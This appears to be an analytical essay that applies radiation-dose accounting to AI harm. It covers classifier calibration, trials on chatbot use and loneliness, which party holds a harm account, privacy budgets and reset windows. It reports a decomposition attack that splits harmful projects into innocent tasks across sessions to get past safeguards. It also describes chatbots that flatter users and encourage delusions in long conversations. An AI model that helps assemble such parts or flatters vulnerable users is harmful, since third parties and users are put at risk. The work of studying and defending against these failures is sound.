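Scores can do very well on this test and still be unsafe to add up. If harmless-looking messages score 0.001 when their true risk is one in a million, each score is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but their total is 1,000 times too high. Checking scores this small takes a lot of labelling. If people label 3,000 messages and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million messages, again with none harmful.

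A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and still useless for personal accounts. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and one user in 1,000 writes all of them. A classifier that scores every message 0.001 is right on average. It would exhaust all 1,000 users' budgets in five days, although 999 of them wrote nothing harmful.

Simple fixes create other problems. If the developer subtracts the average score for harmless messages, any message that scores below that average earns credit, and a user could chat about the weather to make room for a harmful request. If the developer instead ignores scores below 0.05, harmless messages no longer use up the budget, but neither does a long series of messages that each deserve a score of 0.04, which is the kind of series the account was meant to detect.

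### Adding scores from different classifiers

In Publication 60, which the NRC quotes in its 2026 proposal, the ICRP lets people add doses calculated with its old and new weights, but not with anyone else's, and advises against correcting the old values. Mixing old and new doses is tolerable because both start from absorbed dose, a physical quantity, and the weights are successive estimates of the same kind of harm.

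Successive classifiers may not share such a quantity. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 100,000 texts in February 2023 with Perspective, a widely used service for detecting abusive language. Other researchers had scored the same texts with Perspective by September 2020. The average score had fallen from 0.29 to 0.19, and the number of texts rated toxic from 21,744 to 11,676. If harm were counted by adding up these scores, 1,000 typical texts would have counted as 290 units in 2020 and 190 in 2023.

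Multiplying old totals by 19/29 wouldn't correct them, because the scores didn't all move together. About 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic, but 232 went the other way. Scores for threats shifted about four times as far as scores for flirtation. The change was also hard to notice from outside. Within months, the worst-case toxicity measured for one published method of making models less toxic fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the drop. OpenAI does warn developers that it plans to keep upgrading its classifier and that rules based on scores may need recalibration.

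Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model joins a comparison. If the set's scores change, everything in the comparison needs to be rescored. The same check would work for a harm account, but rescoring everything requires keeping users' conversations, which creates its own privacy risk. A developer that has deleted those conversations would have to leave the old total in a separate account.

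Probabilities of a named event are easier to carry over. If last month's payments had a total risk of 0.01, that total still stands after the company replaces the assistant with one that makes half as many mistakes, and each new payment adds half as much risk as before. The same applies to a new monitor, provided that both monitors estimate the chance of the same event and neither underestimates it. Minutes carry over too, although a minute with a more persuasive model may do more harm. The NRC expects operators to document their methods well enough for an outside expert to reconstruct a dose. A record of AI harm would meet that standard by listing the assistant version, the classifier version and the original score with every entry.

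## Does more chatbot use mean more harm to the user?

A limit on minutes or messages makes sense only if using a chatbot more does a person more harm. To set the limit, a developer would also need to know how harm increases with use. Radiation protection uses the linear no-threshold model to relate harm to dose.

### A month of daily conversations

In a large early trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned the topic, which was either anything the participant liked, a set personal question (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped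 modern technology). They then compared the nine groups on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which means compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life.

Participants were not assigned an amount of use, and their individual averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day, with a mean of 5.3. The table gives the main regression coefficients. The first two columns of figures show differences between groups and the last shows a slope, so the sizes in the last column can't be compared with those in the first two.

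| Outcome | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | No clear difference | No clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Assigned at random? | Yes | Yes | No |

A dose limit would depend on the effect of daily time, the one thing here that participants chose for themselves. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that doesn't account for what happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more, even if the talking did no harm.

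The comparisons between groups have a smaller problem. They hold daily use equal, but the assigned mode affected daily use, which averaged 4.4 minutes for text and 6.2 minutes for the engaging voice. Six minutes a day is ordinary for a voice user but a lot for a text user, so the comparison is between average voice users and unusually keen text users. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year might explain the change.

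### Taking the chatbot away

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of the amount of use. The researchers recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The plausible range is almost nothing to about 0.19. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being didn't clearly change.

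Loneliness can't have caused the abstinence here, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. But the study has other weaknesses. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people earned $80 for abstaining for two weeks but less than $6 for one day. Before the final survey, 14% of the 14-day group dropped out, compared with 26% of the other group. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most.

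Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and information, and hardly at all for company. Some of those who gave it up said they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. If the harm is losing this kind of contact, ten minutes with a chatbot do more harm when they replace a conversation with a colleague than at 3 a.m., when everyone else is asleep, but a usage log would record both the same way.

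In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied a chatbot's manner and kept the amount of use roughly constant. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked for five to ten minutes every weekday with one of five versions of a model, which acted anywhere from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health, but it increased attachment, such as sadness when conversations ended.

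About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 given a warm chatbot that discussed emotional topics instead of a cold one that discussed politics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. Comparing them with the four-week group isn't a good test of repeated use, because the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random.

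*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect of the companion on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of that size could easily miss an effect of 0.10 standard deviations.

None of these trials measured loss of skill. In Zhao and colleagues' follow-up survey, people who had gone 14 days without AI reported feeling more competent, by 0.18 standard deviations, though the difference had not been significant when the two weeks ended. People can also feel more competent without being able to write a better essay unaided.

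### Why surveys can't separate cause from selection

In November 2026, Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

That pattern would appear even if companions had no effect. Suppose that 30% of young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones try an AI companion but only a quarter of the others do. Then about a third of young people use one, as in the survey, and 46% of users are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. Companions could even make lonely people slightly less lonely, and users would still be the lonelier group. Such selection is likely in practice. Aalto University researchers interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to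 them during loneliness, grief or a breakup, according to the university's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

Surveying the same people repeatedly shows which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months after that. But the second link appeared only when the study measured isolation with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more use, but use no longer predicted feeling disconnected. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory. Even a clear order wouldn't prove cause, since someone whose best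 friend is about to move away might start using a chatbot before feeling lonely.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no direct link with well-being at the end. People who were still heavily involved after a year had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured all three in the final survey, so unhappiness may have led to the heavy use. The estimated indirect effect of early use was also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

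### Is there a safe amount?

Zhao and colleagues found that the time people spent with chatbots each day made practically no difference to how far their loneliness fell when they stopped. If harm were proportional to time, giving up a two-hour daily habit should help eight times as much as giving up a 15-minute one. Zhao's estimate is rough, because participants reported their own daily time and the margin of error is about as large as the average effect. People with older ChatGPT accounts, however, benefited more from stopping. Perhaps the harm builds up over years, or perhaps early users differ from later ones.

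The MIT and OpenAI trial can't show whether harm begins with the first minute of daily chatbot use or only after, say, the twentieth. Fang and colleagues fitted straight lines to data from people who mostly talked for about five minutes a day, and such a line would slope upwards in either case. The slope also depended on the product. As daily use rose, socialising fell faster with the neutral voice than with text.

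A little chatbot use may help, at least briefly. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion app eased loneliness about as well as talking to a person. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that in Folk and Dunn's surveys, even small increases in use made people lonelier. Both could be true over different periods. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm versions of the chatbot improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the weeks and left no lasting benefit.

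Surveys of general internet use suggest a curved relationship between use and life satisfaction. The World Happiness Report (2026) links communication and learning online with higher life satisfaction, but finds lower satisfaction at very high levels of every online activity. These surveys have the same selection problem, and chatbots may not resemble social networks.

Harm could also be confined to vulnerable people, although researchers disagree about who they are. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions. Fang and colleagues found more loneliness after the month among people who readily form strong attachments. Both findings are correlations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*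 (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week randomised trial in which a flattering chatbot did not have larger effects on people with weaker social networks.

Rare, severe harms hardly appear in trials. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 981 participants would include, on average, fewer than one such person in a given week. The average effect in a trial can therefore be near zero even if chatbot use severely harms a few people.

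### The same minutes with different content

Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is the clearest evidence that the content of chatbot use matters separately from the amount. They had 1,364 American adults discuss personal dilemmas in 12 sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of the same model, or use no chatbot. Afterwards, people with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. The difference, 0.20 standard deviations, is twice the effect that giving up AI for two weeks had on loneliness, though the comparison is only rough because the outcomes differ. Both groups were assigned the same number of sessions, so a limit based on sessions would have treated them identically.

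People may also choose the more harmful content. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 55% preferred to continue with the flattering one.

Radiation specialists weight doses by type of radiation, but nobody could use these trials to calculate similar weights for the content of chatbot conversations. The results conflict even on whether personal conversations deserve a higher weight. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics left people in slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and more reliant on the chatbot. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, personal topics increased loneliness but reduced dependence. The results may conflict because the researchers used different measures and compared personal topics with different alternatives.

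### What happens in long conversations

For delusions, the best evidence concerns the chatbot's behaviour. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took real chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had other models write the next reply. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation and kept the final exchange the same, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

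Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of replies that encouraged delusions by about 4 percentage points. The rate of replies that treated the chat as a relationship, for example by expressing romantic feelings, rose by about 6 points. The rates of flattery and active help with harmful acts didn't clearly change. These effects remained after the researchers allowed for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

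Because Moore and colleagues controlled the length, a user's worsening state can't explain the result. But they picked conversations that had gone badly, so the rates don't describe ordinary chats, and they measured replies, not what users came to believe. The choice of model mattered far more than length. In shorter excerpts, the rate of replies that encouraged delusions ranged from about 11% for GPT-5.4 mini to 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. At 4 percentage points per 100 messages, a difference that large would take almost 1,500 messages.

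Safeguards can also fail because a user reveals distress in pieces. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote everyday conversations in which a user drops five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The hints came either together in the 21st message or one at a time during the conversation. Mental health support workers decided how strongly the assistant should respond, and their answers were almost the same for both versions. GPT-5.5 met their standard in 59% of conversations when the hints came together and 3% when they were spread out. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 97% and 87%.

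Both versions were 21 messages long, so counting messages couldn't have distinguished them. This is closer to assembling parts than to gradual build-up, since poor sleep or a skipped meal is unremarkable until someone connects it with the rest. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and classifiers that companies add to their products, and these might have caught more. They note, though, that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

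Checking the content of messages can help even without a running total. In experiments in *AI Psychosis* (2026), giving a chatbot a score for signs of delusion in the user's latest message slowed or reversed the growth of delusional language in several families of models. A message count could also understate the danger of short conversations, because it would record them as small doses. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) warns that people often turn to a chatbot briefly at an emotional peak, and that a system that seems stable over a long chat may be riskier in those first few messages.

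### Where a count could still be useful

Minutes of chatbot use can't serve as a dose for adults in general. The effects are small on average and depend partly on what people talk about and what they give up to use the chatbot. No trial has assigned people to different daily amounts, such as 10, 30 and 90 minutes. A developer who capped use at an hour a day could not say how much loneliness the cap would prevent.

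The evidence for using a message count is stronger within a single conversation when the user is already expressing delusional beliefs or suicidal thoughts. A developer could use the count to decide when to examine the conversation more closely. But it would track how much the chatbot's safeguards had weakened, not how much the user had already been harmed. Starting a new conversation that doesn't include the old messages might restore the safeguards, but it wouldn't undo a false belief.

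Heavy users of AI companions who have few friends are the most plausible candidates for a limit on minutes. Testing such a limit would take a large trial. Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two groups requires roughly 1,600 people in each, though fewer would be enough if repeated measurements made the estimates more precise. Assigning lonely people to more use would be hard to justify, but researchers could assign some of them to cut down by different amounts. Teenagers would need their own trial, since the large trials so far recruited adults.

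For the student with the chatbot-written essays, it would probably make more sense to count those essays than to count minutes of use. An hour spent arguing with a chatbot about a draft might improve the student's writing, while requesting a finished essay takes a minute. It would also make sense to check the count against what the student can write without help.

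## Whose account should be charged?

Suppose the student gets half of the essays from one company's chatbot and half from another's. Each company counts correctly but records only half of the true total. Using two accounts at one company would also cause an undercount, while sharing a login with a sibling would cause an overcount.

An account can belong to the person who suffers the harm or to whoever causes it. A dose record belongs to the worker who might get cancer. A user who collects harmless-looking answers until they add up to something dangerous is causing harm, and the victims may be people who have never used the system.

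### What each account can detect

The narrowest option is an account for one session. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which every turn scores below the per-turn limit but the conversation as a whole gradually becomes unsafe. A session total can catch this, but it resets to zero when the user opens a new chat.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much a new chat helps an attacker. They split two harmful projects into innocent-looking tasks and gave the tasks to nine models. The attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when one message contained all the tasks, 26% when the tasks came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each task had its own session. Some models did no worse with separate sessions, but others lost the context they needed to recognise the project.

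Isak and Dressman propose keeping a checklist for each user ID that records which components the user has obtained so far. Obtaining the same component twice adds nothing. They argue against a single harm score because nobody knows in advance which harmless component will matter later.

Some products may not keep such records. *The Violation State* (2026) describes 30 separate sessions in which a researcher broke ChatGPT's copyright rules. Each new session began with the same safety behaviour as the first. This doesn't rule out account-level checks that run over longer periods.

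The table shows what accounts with different holders could detect, assuming that the charges are right.

| Account holder | Repeated chance | Gradual build-up | Assembly from parts | Population spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Risk within one session | Rarely | If one session contains all the parts | No |
| User | That user's total risk | If the user has one account and one provider | If the user has one account and one provider | No |
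| Agent or deployment | Total risk to the company that runs it | No, unless it serves the same people for a long time | If the parts pass through the same agents | Only its own share |
| Provider | Expected number of events among its users | Only as an average | Only if it links sessions and users | Its own share |
| Population | Expected number of events overall | Only as an average | Only if providers link their records | Yes |

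### When every user is within budget

Suppose an assistant answers questions about medicines, and each answer has a one in a million chance of causing a serious injury. The company allows each user a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is enough for 100 questions. It also has a budget of 100 expected injuries a year across all users.

If 30 million people each ask 20 questions a year, each person uses a fifth of the personal budget, but the expected number of injuries is 600, six times the company's limit.

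The company could try to fix this by cutting personal budgets. To guarantee a total of 100, it would have to limit each person to a risk of 1 in 300,000, or three questions a year, which would make the assistant nearly useless. Making the answers six times safer would also bring the total down to 100. When a population account runs out, the provider usually has to change the product, because no particular user has done anything unusual.

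The ICRP's warning about collective dose applies here too, but this company answers 600 million questions a year and could look for the injuries. The figure of 600 injuries is also an average, and one faulty update could cause more than that in a week.

Adding expected harm across people can give the wrong answer even if the estimates are perfect. Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who claims that most people would consider one premature death worse than any number of moderate headaches. But if each headache counts as some harm, a simple sum will make enough headaches worse than the death. In a harm account, enough mildly annoying answers would likewise use as much of the budget as a fatal one.

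Norcross adds a third case, in which five million people each take a one in a million risk of dying. People seem to think this risk is worse than one death if it comes from poisonous gas, but less bad than the headaches if it comes from driving to buy headache tablets. These judgments form a circle, in which the death is worse than the headaches, the headaches are worse than the risk, and the risk is worse than the death. Beckers and colleagues break the circle by giving the two risks different weights. People treat the familiar risk of driving as practically zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, although the probabilities are equal.

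This may well explain how people judge such cases, but it would be a bad way to set charges, because the same number of injuries would count for less as AI assistants became as familiar as cars. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which defends a rival definition of harm, also objects that it's unclear how to choose the weights systematically.

The other alternative Beckers and colleagues discuss is to total the harm and add a penalty, α, if some group suffers disproportionately. Someone has to list the groups in advance. A group counts as disproportionately harmed if its average harm exceeds the population's by more than a chosen amount, β.

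Suppose that half of the 600 injuries fall on the three million users who take blood thinners. Their risk is 1 in 10,000, which is five times the average but still within the personal budget. With β at 1 in 20,000 and α at 500, the company's score is 1,100. Under the rule, a version of the assistant that injured 1,000 people spread evenly over all users would then rank as better. It would spare 200 people on blood thinners and injure 600 more of the other users. Some people would accept that trade and many wouldn't, so whoever sets α is making a moral decision. Reporting each group's total next to the overall total would at least show the choice, and separate budgets for grave and trivial harms would deal with the headaches.

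### Dose records that follow the worker

Radiation limits apply to the person, wherever the dose comes from. The European Union (2014) requires its member states to limit the sum of a worker's doses from all authorised practices. US limits work similarly. The NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers* considers an employee who truthfully says that he has no other radiation job, then three months later starts working evenings at a second site without telling the first. If he receives 30 mSv at each site, his total of 60 mSv exceeds the American limit of 50 mSv, even though neither site has exceeded it.

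According to the NRC, the first employer has broken the rules even though it asked. It needs a continuing way to learn about other jobs, so asking once isn't enough. When it finds out, it must go back and add the missing dose, and report the overexposure even if the year has ended. The second employer has the same duties.

Contractors who move between sites make this harder. In the early 1980s they received 80% or more of the total dose at most nuclear facilities, but each site measured only the dose they received there. One solution is a booklet that the worker carries. GRS's *Radiation passbook* explains that in Germany the company checks the booklet before work starts, to make sure the planned job can't take the worker over a limit, and records the new dose at the end. In Britain, HSE's *Radiation Passbook* tells employers to update the booklet before the worker leaves the site, or at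 agreed intervals on longer jobs. European Union countries also keep national data systems of individual doses.

People who live near a nuclear plant don't carry dose booklets. Regulators protect them by capping the dose that each source may give to any member of the public. This cap, called a constraint, is set below the personal limit. If the constraint is 0.25 mSv a year and the limit is 1 mSv, a person could live beside four such plants without exceeding the limit, and nobody would have to record where that person lives.

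### One event, one user or one device

Differential privacy limits how much a result can change when one record changes, so the guarantee depends on what counts as a record. NIST defines *event-level privacy* for databases that differ in one event, such as a single transaction. User-level privacy covers everything a person has contributed.

Suppose a company publishes statistics about chatbot messages with an ε of 0.01 for each message. Adding or removing one message changes the odds of any result by at most about 1%. For a user who sent 500 messages, the same release with the same noise has an ε of up to 5, so adding or removing all of that user's messages could change the odds by a factor of up to 148. *Element Level Differential Privacy* (2019) says that protecting single events is of limited value for this reason, but that protecting whole users may require too much noise to be practical.

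Published figures can therefore mislead. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) points out that Facebook's release of data about web links protected single actions, not users. Organisations that publish monthly often protect each month of a person's data separately. Küchler and colleagues note that this assumes nobody can link the person's data across months. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) says that designers lack detailed guidance on which unit to protect.

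A claim about AI harm is also incomplete unless it states what the risk covers. "A risk below 1 in 10,000" could be excellent if it covers a user's whole year, but terrible if it covers a single message.

### Nested budgets in a web browser

*Attribution Level 1* (2026), from the web standards consortium W3C, is a draft standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to purchases without tracking individuals. Each privacy budget covers one browser profile, one website that requests information, and one week, so someone with a phone and a laptop has a separate budget on each. W3C says that the ideal unit would be a person, but that no useful system can guarantee this.

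The draft has adopted a method for managing these budgets from *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Suppose you see a shoe advertisement on a news site in week 1 and another on a blog in week 2, and you buy the shoes in week 3. Your browser has stored both advertisements. The shop and the advertising company that placed them each ask your browser for a report, with an ε of 0.2 and a maximum purchase of $150. You spent $75, half the maximum, so for each report your browser charges half of the 0.2, or 0.1, to each week with a relevant advertisement. It charges nothing to week 3, which had none.

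Each charge has to fit within several budgets at once. The table shows those for week 1.

| Budget for week 1 | At the start | After the shop's report | After the advertising company's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own budget | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The advertising company's own budget | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Whole browser | 4 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Quota for advertisements on the news site | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
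| Quota for purchases at the shop | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

If any of these budgets has too little left for the full deduction, the browser leaves out that week's data and deducts nothing from any of them. If every week is left out, the report is blank. The website still receives an encrypted report and can't tell whether it is blank. An outside service then sums many people's reports and adds noise.

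The quotas are meant to stop one party from using up the shared budget. In Tholoniat and colleagues' tests, each site could use up to 1 unit of privacy budget, and the whole browser had 8. Without quotas, a malicious site could send a visitor through eight web addresses it owned and use up the whole budget in one visit. The limit on each site doesn't prevent this, because new addresses are cheap. Honest shops would then get blank reports for the rest of the period.

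Big Bird limits how much of the shared budget can go to advertisements on any one site, and how much to purchases on any one site. It also lets each user click bring in only two or three new sites. An attacker then needs many clicks from real people, which are much harder to get than web addresses.

The tests used records of 4.6 million advertisements shown on 1.4 million devices. Without an attack, the typical error in a shop's statistics was 5.2%. An attack on a shared budget with no quotas raised it to 48.5%, while Big Bird kept it at about 5.5%. An attacker who somehow knew every device's remaining quotas could still raise the error to 28.6%.

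Tholoniat and colleagues also proved that the separate budgets for each site don't guarantee what they seem to, even if the sites never cooperate. One shop may use its reports to improve its advertisements and win customers from a rival. The rival's data then reflects what the first shop learned, but the rival's budget isn't charged for it. The budget for the whole browser doesn't have this flaw because it covers all the sites. But W3C says this budget has to be so large to serve many sites that it can't provide meaningful protection alone. The tests used a budget of 8, which is already above the level of about 7 at which Küchler and colleagues estimate that the guarantee stops meaning much.

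Keeping a separate harm account at each AI company has a similar flaw. If one company's assistant reveals the first of the two numbers for the safe and another company's assistant reveals the second, neither account shows a charge.

### Second accounts, agents and bystanders

AI companies already have trouble recognising a returning user. The German broadcaster DW reports that in June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said the killer had used a second ChatGPT account, which it discovered only after the killer's name became public, even though it had a system for detecting banned users who return. Nobody knows whether linking the accounts would have changed anything, but a harm account tied to a login would have started again from zero with the second login.

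Shared logins create the opposite problem. If a family of four uses one account, a parent's 40 questions about medicines may leave no budget for anyone else, and a limit meant for adults will apply to a 14-year-old. Giving each person a profile with its own limit, within a household total, would help if people used the right profile.

For agents, the obvious holder is the company or person that assigns the work. An account for each agent would be easy to evade, even by accident, because an agent that starts ten helpers would create ten fresh budgets. The helpers' budgets should come out of the budget of the agent that started them, so that creating more agents never creates more budget. The provider should record the same charges, since it can repair a faulty model and its customers can't. (Adding the customer's total to the provider's would count every harm twice.)

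Outsiders might also be able to use up an agent's budget. Suppose a company's email agent adds a charge whenever it handles a suspicious message. A competitor could send it 1,000 of them and shut it down for the day. Big Bird's approach suggests a quota for each sender, and a rule that stops a person from getting 50 quotas by creating 50 email addresses.

Bystanders have no account to charge. A small restaurant might receive 60 calls a day from AI agents looking for tables, while each user's record shows only one. Radiation protection handles people without dosimeters by estimating the dose to a "representative person", someone typical of the more highly exposed members of the public, excluding those with extreme or rare habits. An AI provider could likewise estimate the calls received by a restaurant that gets more than most, and limit how many of them its own agents make. This would work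 for calls and emails, which a provider can count, but it wouldn't help a person if a chatbot kept repeating the same false accusation about them.

### Is a shared register worth the loss of privacy?

A register shared by all providers would solve the problem of the student with two chatbots. Radiation protection shows that such a register can work. European Union countries must keep a worker's dose record until the worker turns, or would have turned, 75, and for at least 30 years after the radiation work ends. Workers can ask to see their results.

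But a dose record reveals little beyond where someone worked and how much radiation they received. A harm record could reveal that someone had asked about suicide or become dependent on a companion app, even if it contained only a total for each category. It would also cover everyone who uses AI, and its entries would come from classifiers, which make much larger errors than dosimeters do.

Suppose 10 million people are on the register and 100 of them are assembling something dangerous. A detector that caught all 100 but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would flag about 10,000 innocent people. At present, a wrong flag affects someone's account with one company. A register could spread it to every other company, and perhaps to an employer or the police.

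For harms to the users themselves, there are less intrusive options. People could carry their own record, like the passbook, on a phone that adds up their use of different services and shows the total only to them. Regulators could also copy the constraint. If most people use no more than four services, each provider could allow a quarter of the personal budget without anyone having to know which services a person uses. The drawback is that someone who uses only one service would get only a quarter of the budget. Providers could also publish population totals without names, using differential privacy.

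None of this helps with assembly from parts, because a limit of a quarter of the budget doesn't stop someone whose recorded charges are all zero, and a person collecting dangerous parts wouldn't show the passbook. The best case for a shared register is therefore limited to a few extremely dangerous subjects and to people whom a human reviewer has already checked. Even that register would miss anyone who used a false name, and the people it was meant to find would have the strongest reason to use one.

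## When should an account reset, and what should happen near its limit?

If a harm account never drops old charges, even a careful user will eventually reach the limit, but if it drops them too soon, it will show zero while the harm is still there. A sensible rule is to remove a charge only as fast as the harm or risk behind it fades. A restaurant recovers fairly quickly from a week of unwanted calls from AI agents, but the code to a safe is just as useful to a thief a year later.

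### Four ways to drop old charges

A calendar window resets the account to zero on a fixed date. If the limit is 10 a week and the account resets at the end of Sunday, a user can add 10 on Sunday and 10 on Monday. That makes 20 in two days, even though the account never shows more than 10.

A rolling window adds up the charges from the last seven days, so no seven-day period can total more than 10. The system has to store the date of every charge, and each charge still disappears all at once when it is a week old.

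In a decaying total, charges shrink gradually. If *h* is the half-life in days and *t* is the number of days since the last update,

new total = old total × 2^(−*t*/*h*) + new charge.

The system needs to store only the total and the date of the last update, which is also better for privacy. With a half-life of seven days, the total keeps about 90.6% of its value from one day to the next. If a user adds a steady 1 a day, the total climbs until the daily loss equals the daily charge, at

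1 / (1 − 2^(−1/7)) ≈ 10.6.

A limit of 10 would stop this user on the 29th day, whereas a rolling weekly total would stay at 7 forever.

A lifetime total keeps every charge at full size. The table shows the most each method allows with a limit of 10 if the system adds charges once a day.

| Type of window | In two days | In seven days | Weekly average over the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar week | 20 | 20 | 10 |
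| Rolling seven days | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Decaying, half-life of seven days | 10.9 | 15.7 | 6.6 |
| Lifetime | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The decaying total is looser than the rolling window over one week but stricter over a year. Someone who adds 10 on the first day can add another 0.94 on the second, because the first charge has shrunk by that much, but some of it still counts a month later.

### Yearly limits on a lifelong risk

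Radiation protection seems to break the principle, because the total that employers compare with the annual limit goes back to zero every year. The Health Physics Society explains that the body doesn't store radiation but the risk of cancer accumulates, so a dose from 20 years ago should still count.

The NRC divides a tolerable lifetime dose into yearly portions because it considers a worker's total lifetime exposure impractical to measure. A short window also suits burns and other tissue damage, because the body can heal between small doses.

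Doses that stay within an annual limit can still add up to too much over a career. The Health Physics Society gives the example of a worker who receives 30 mSv every year from age 18 to 65. Each year is within the American limit of 50 mSv, but the career total is 1.41 Sv, about 40% above what the ICRP considers tolerable. In guidance that is not legally binding, the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements recommends that a worker's total in millisieverts stay below ten times his or her age, which is 650 mSv at 65. A worker who started at 18 and received the legal maximum every year would exceed the recommended total in the fifth year, and one who received the ICRP's average limit of 20 mSv a year would reach it at 36.

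Averaging over several years gives employers some flexibility without changing the long-run total. The ICRP, quoted by the NRC, argued that rigid annual limits would be too restrictive because the harm depends on the dose accumulated over many years.

The NRC's 2026 proposal would apply the same idea to higher doses. An employer could approve up to 100 mSv for a worker in one year, twice the annual limit, if the worker's total for that year and the previous four stayed within 250 mSv. Someone who had received 10 mSv in each of the last four years would have used 40 of the 250 and could receive the full 100. The next year, the total for the previous four years would be 130, leaving room for another 100. If one job ended in December and the next began in January, the worker could receive 200 mSv within a few weeks, much like the user who adds 20 on Sunday and Monday.

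Under the linear no-threshold model, the timing of a dose makes no difference to cancer risk. But the proposal could raise workers' total doses, because any unused part of the annual limit, which now expires at the end of the year, would stay available for four more years. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, told Nuclear News that she doesn't see how the NRC can extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. She also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses.

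The NRC does consider lifetime exposure in its procedure for letting workers exceed the annual limit in exceptional circumstances. The employer must first establish the worker's lifetime dose history, and the extra dose over a lifetime can't exceed five times the annual limit. No employer has used the procedure since it began in 1991, and the NRC blames the paperwork. An AI provider that logs charges automatically could keep a lifetime total more easily, at least for users who stay with one account.

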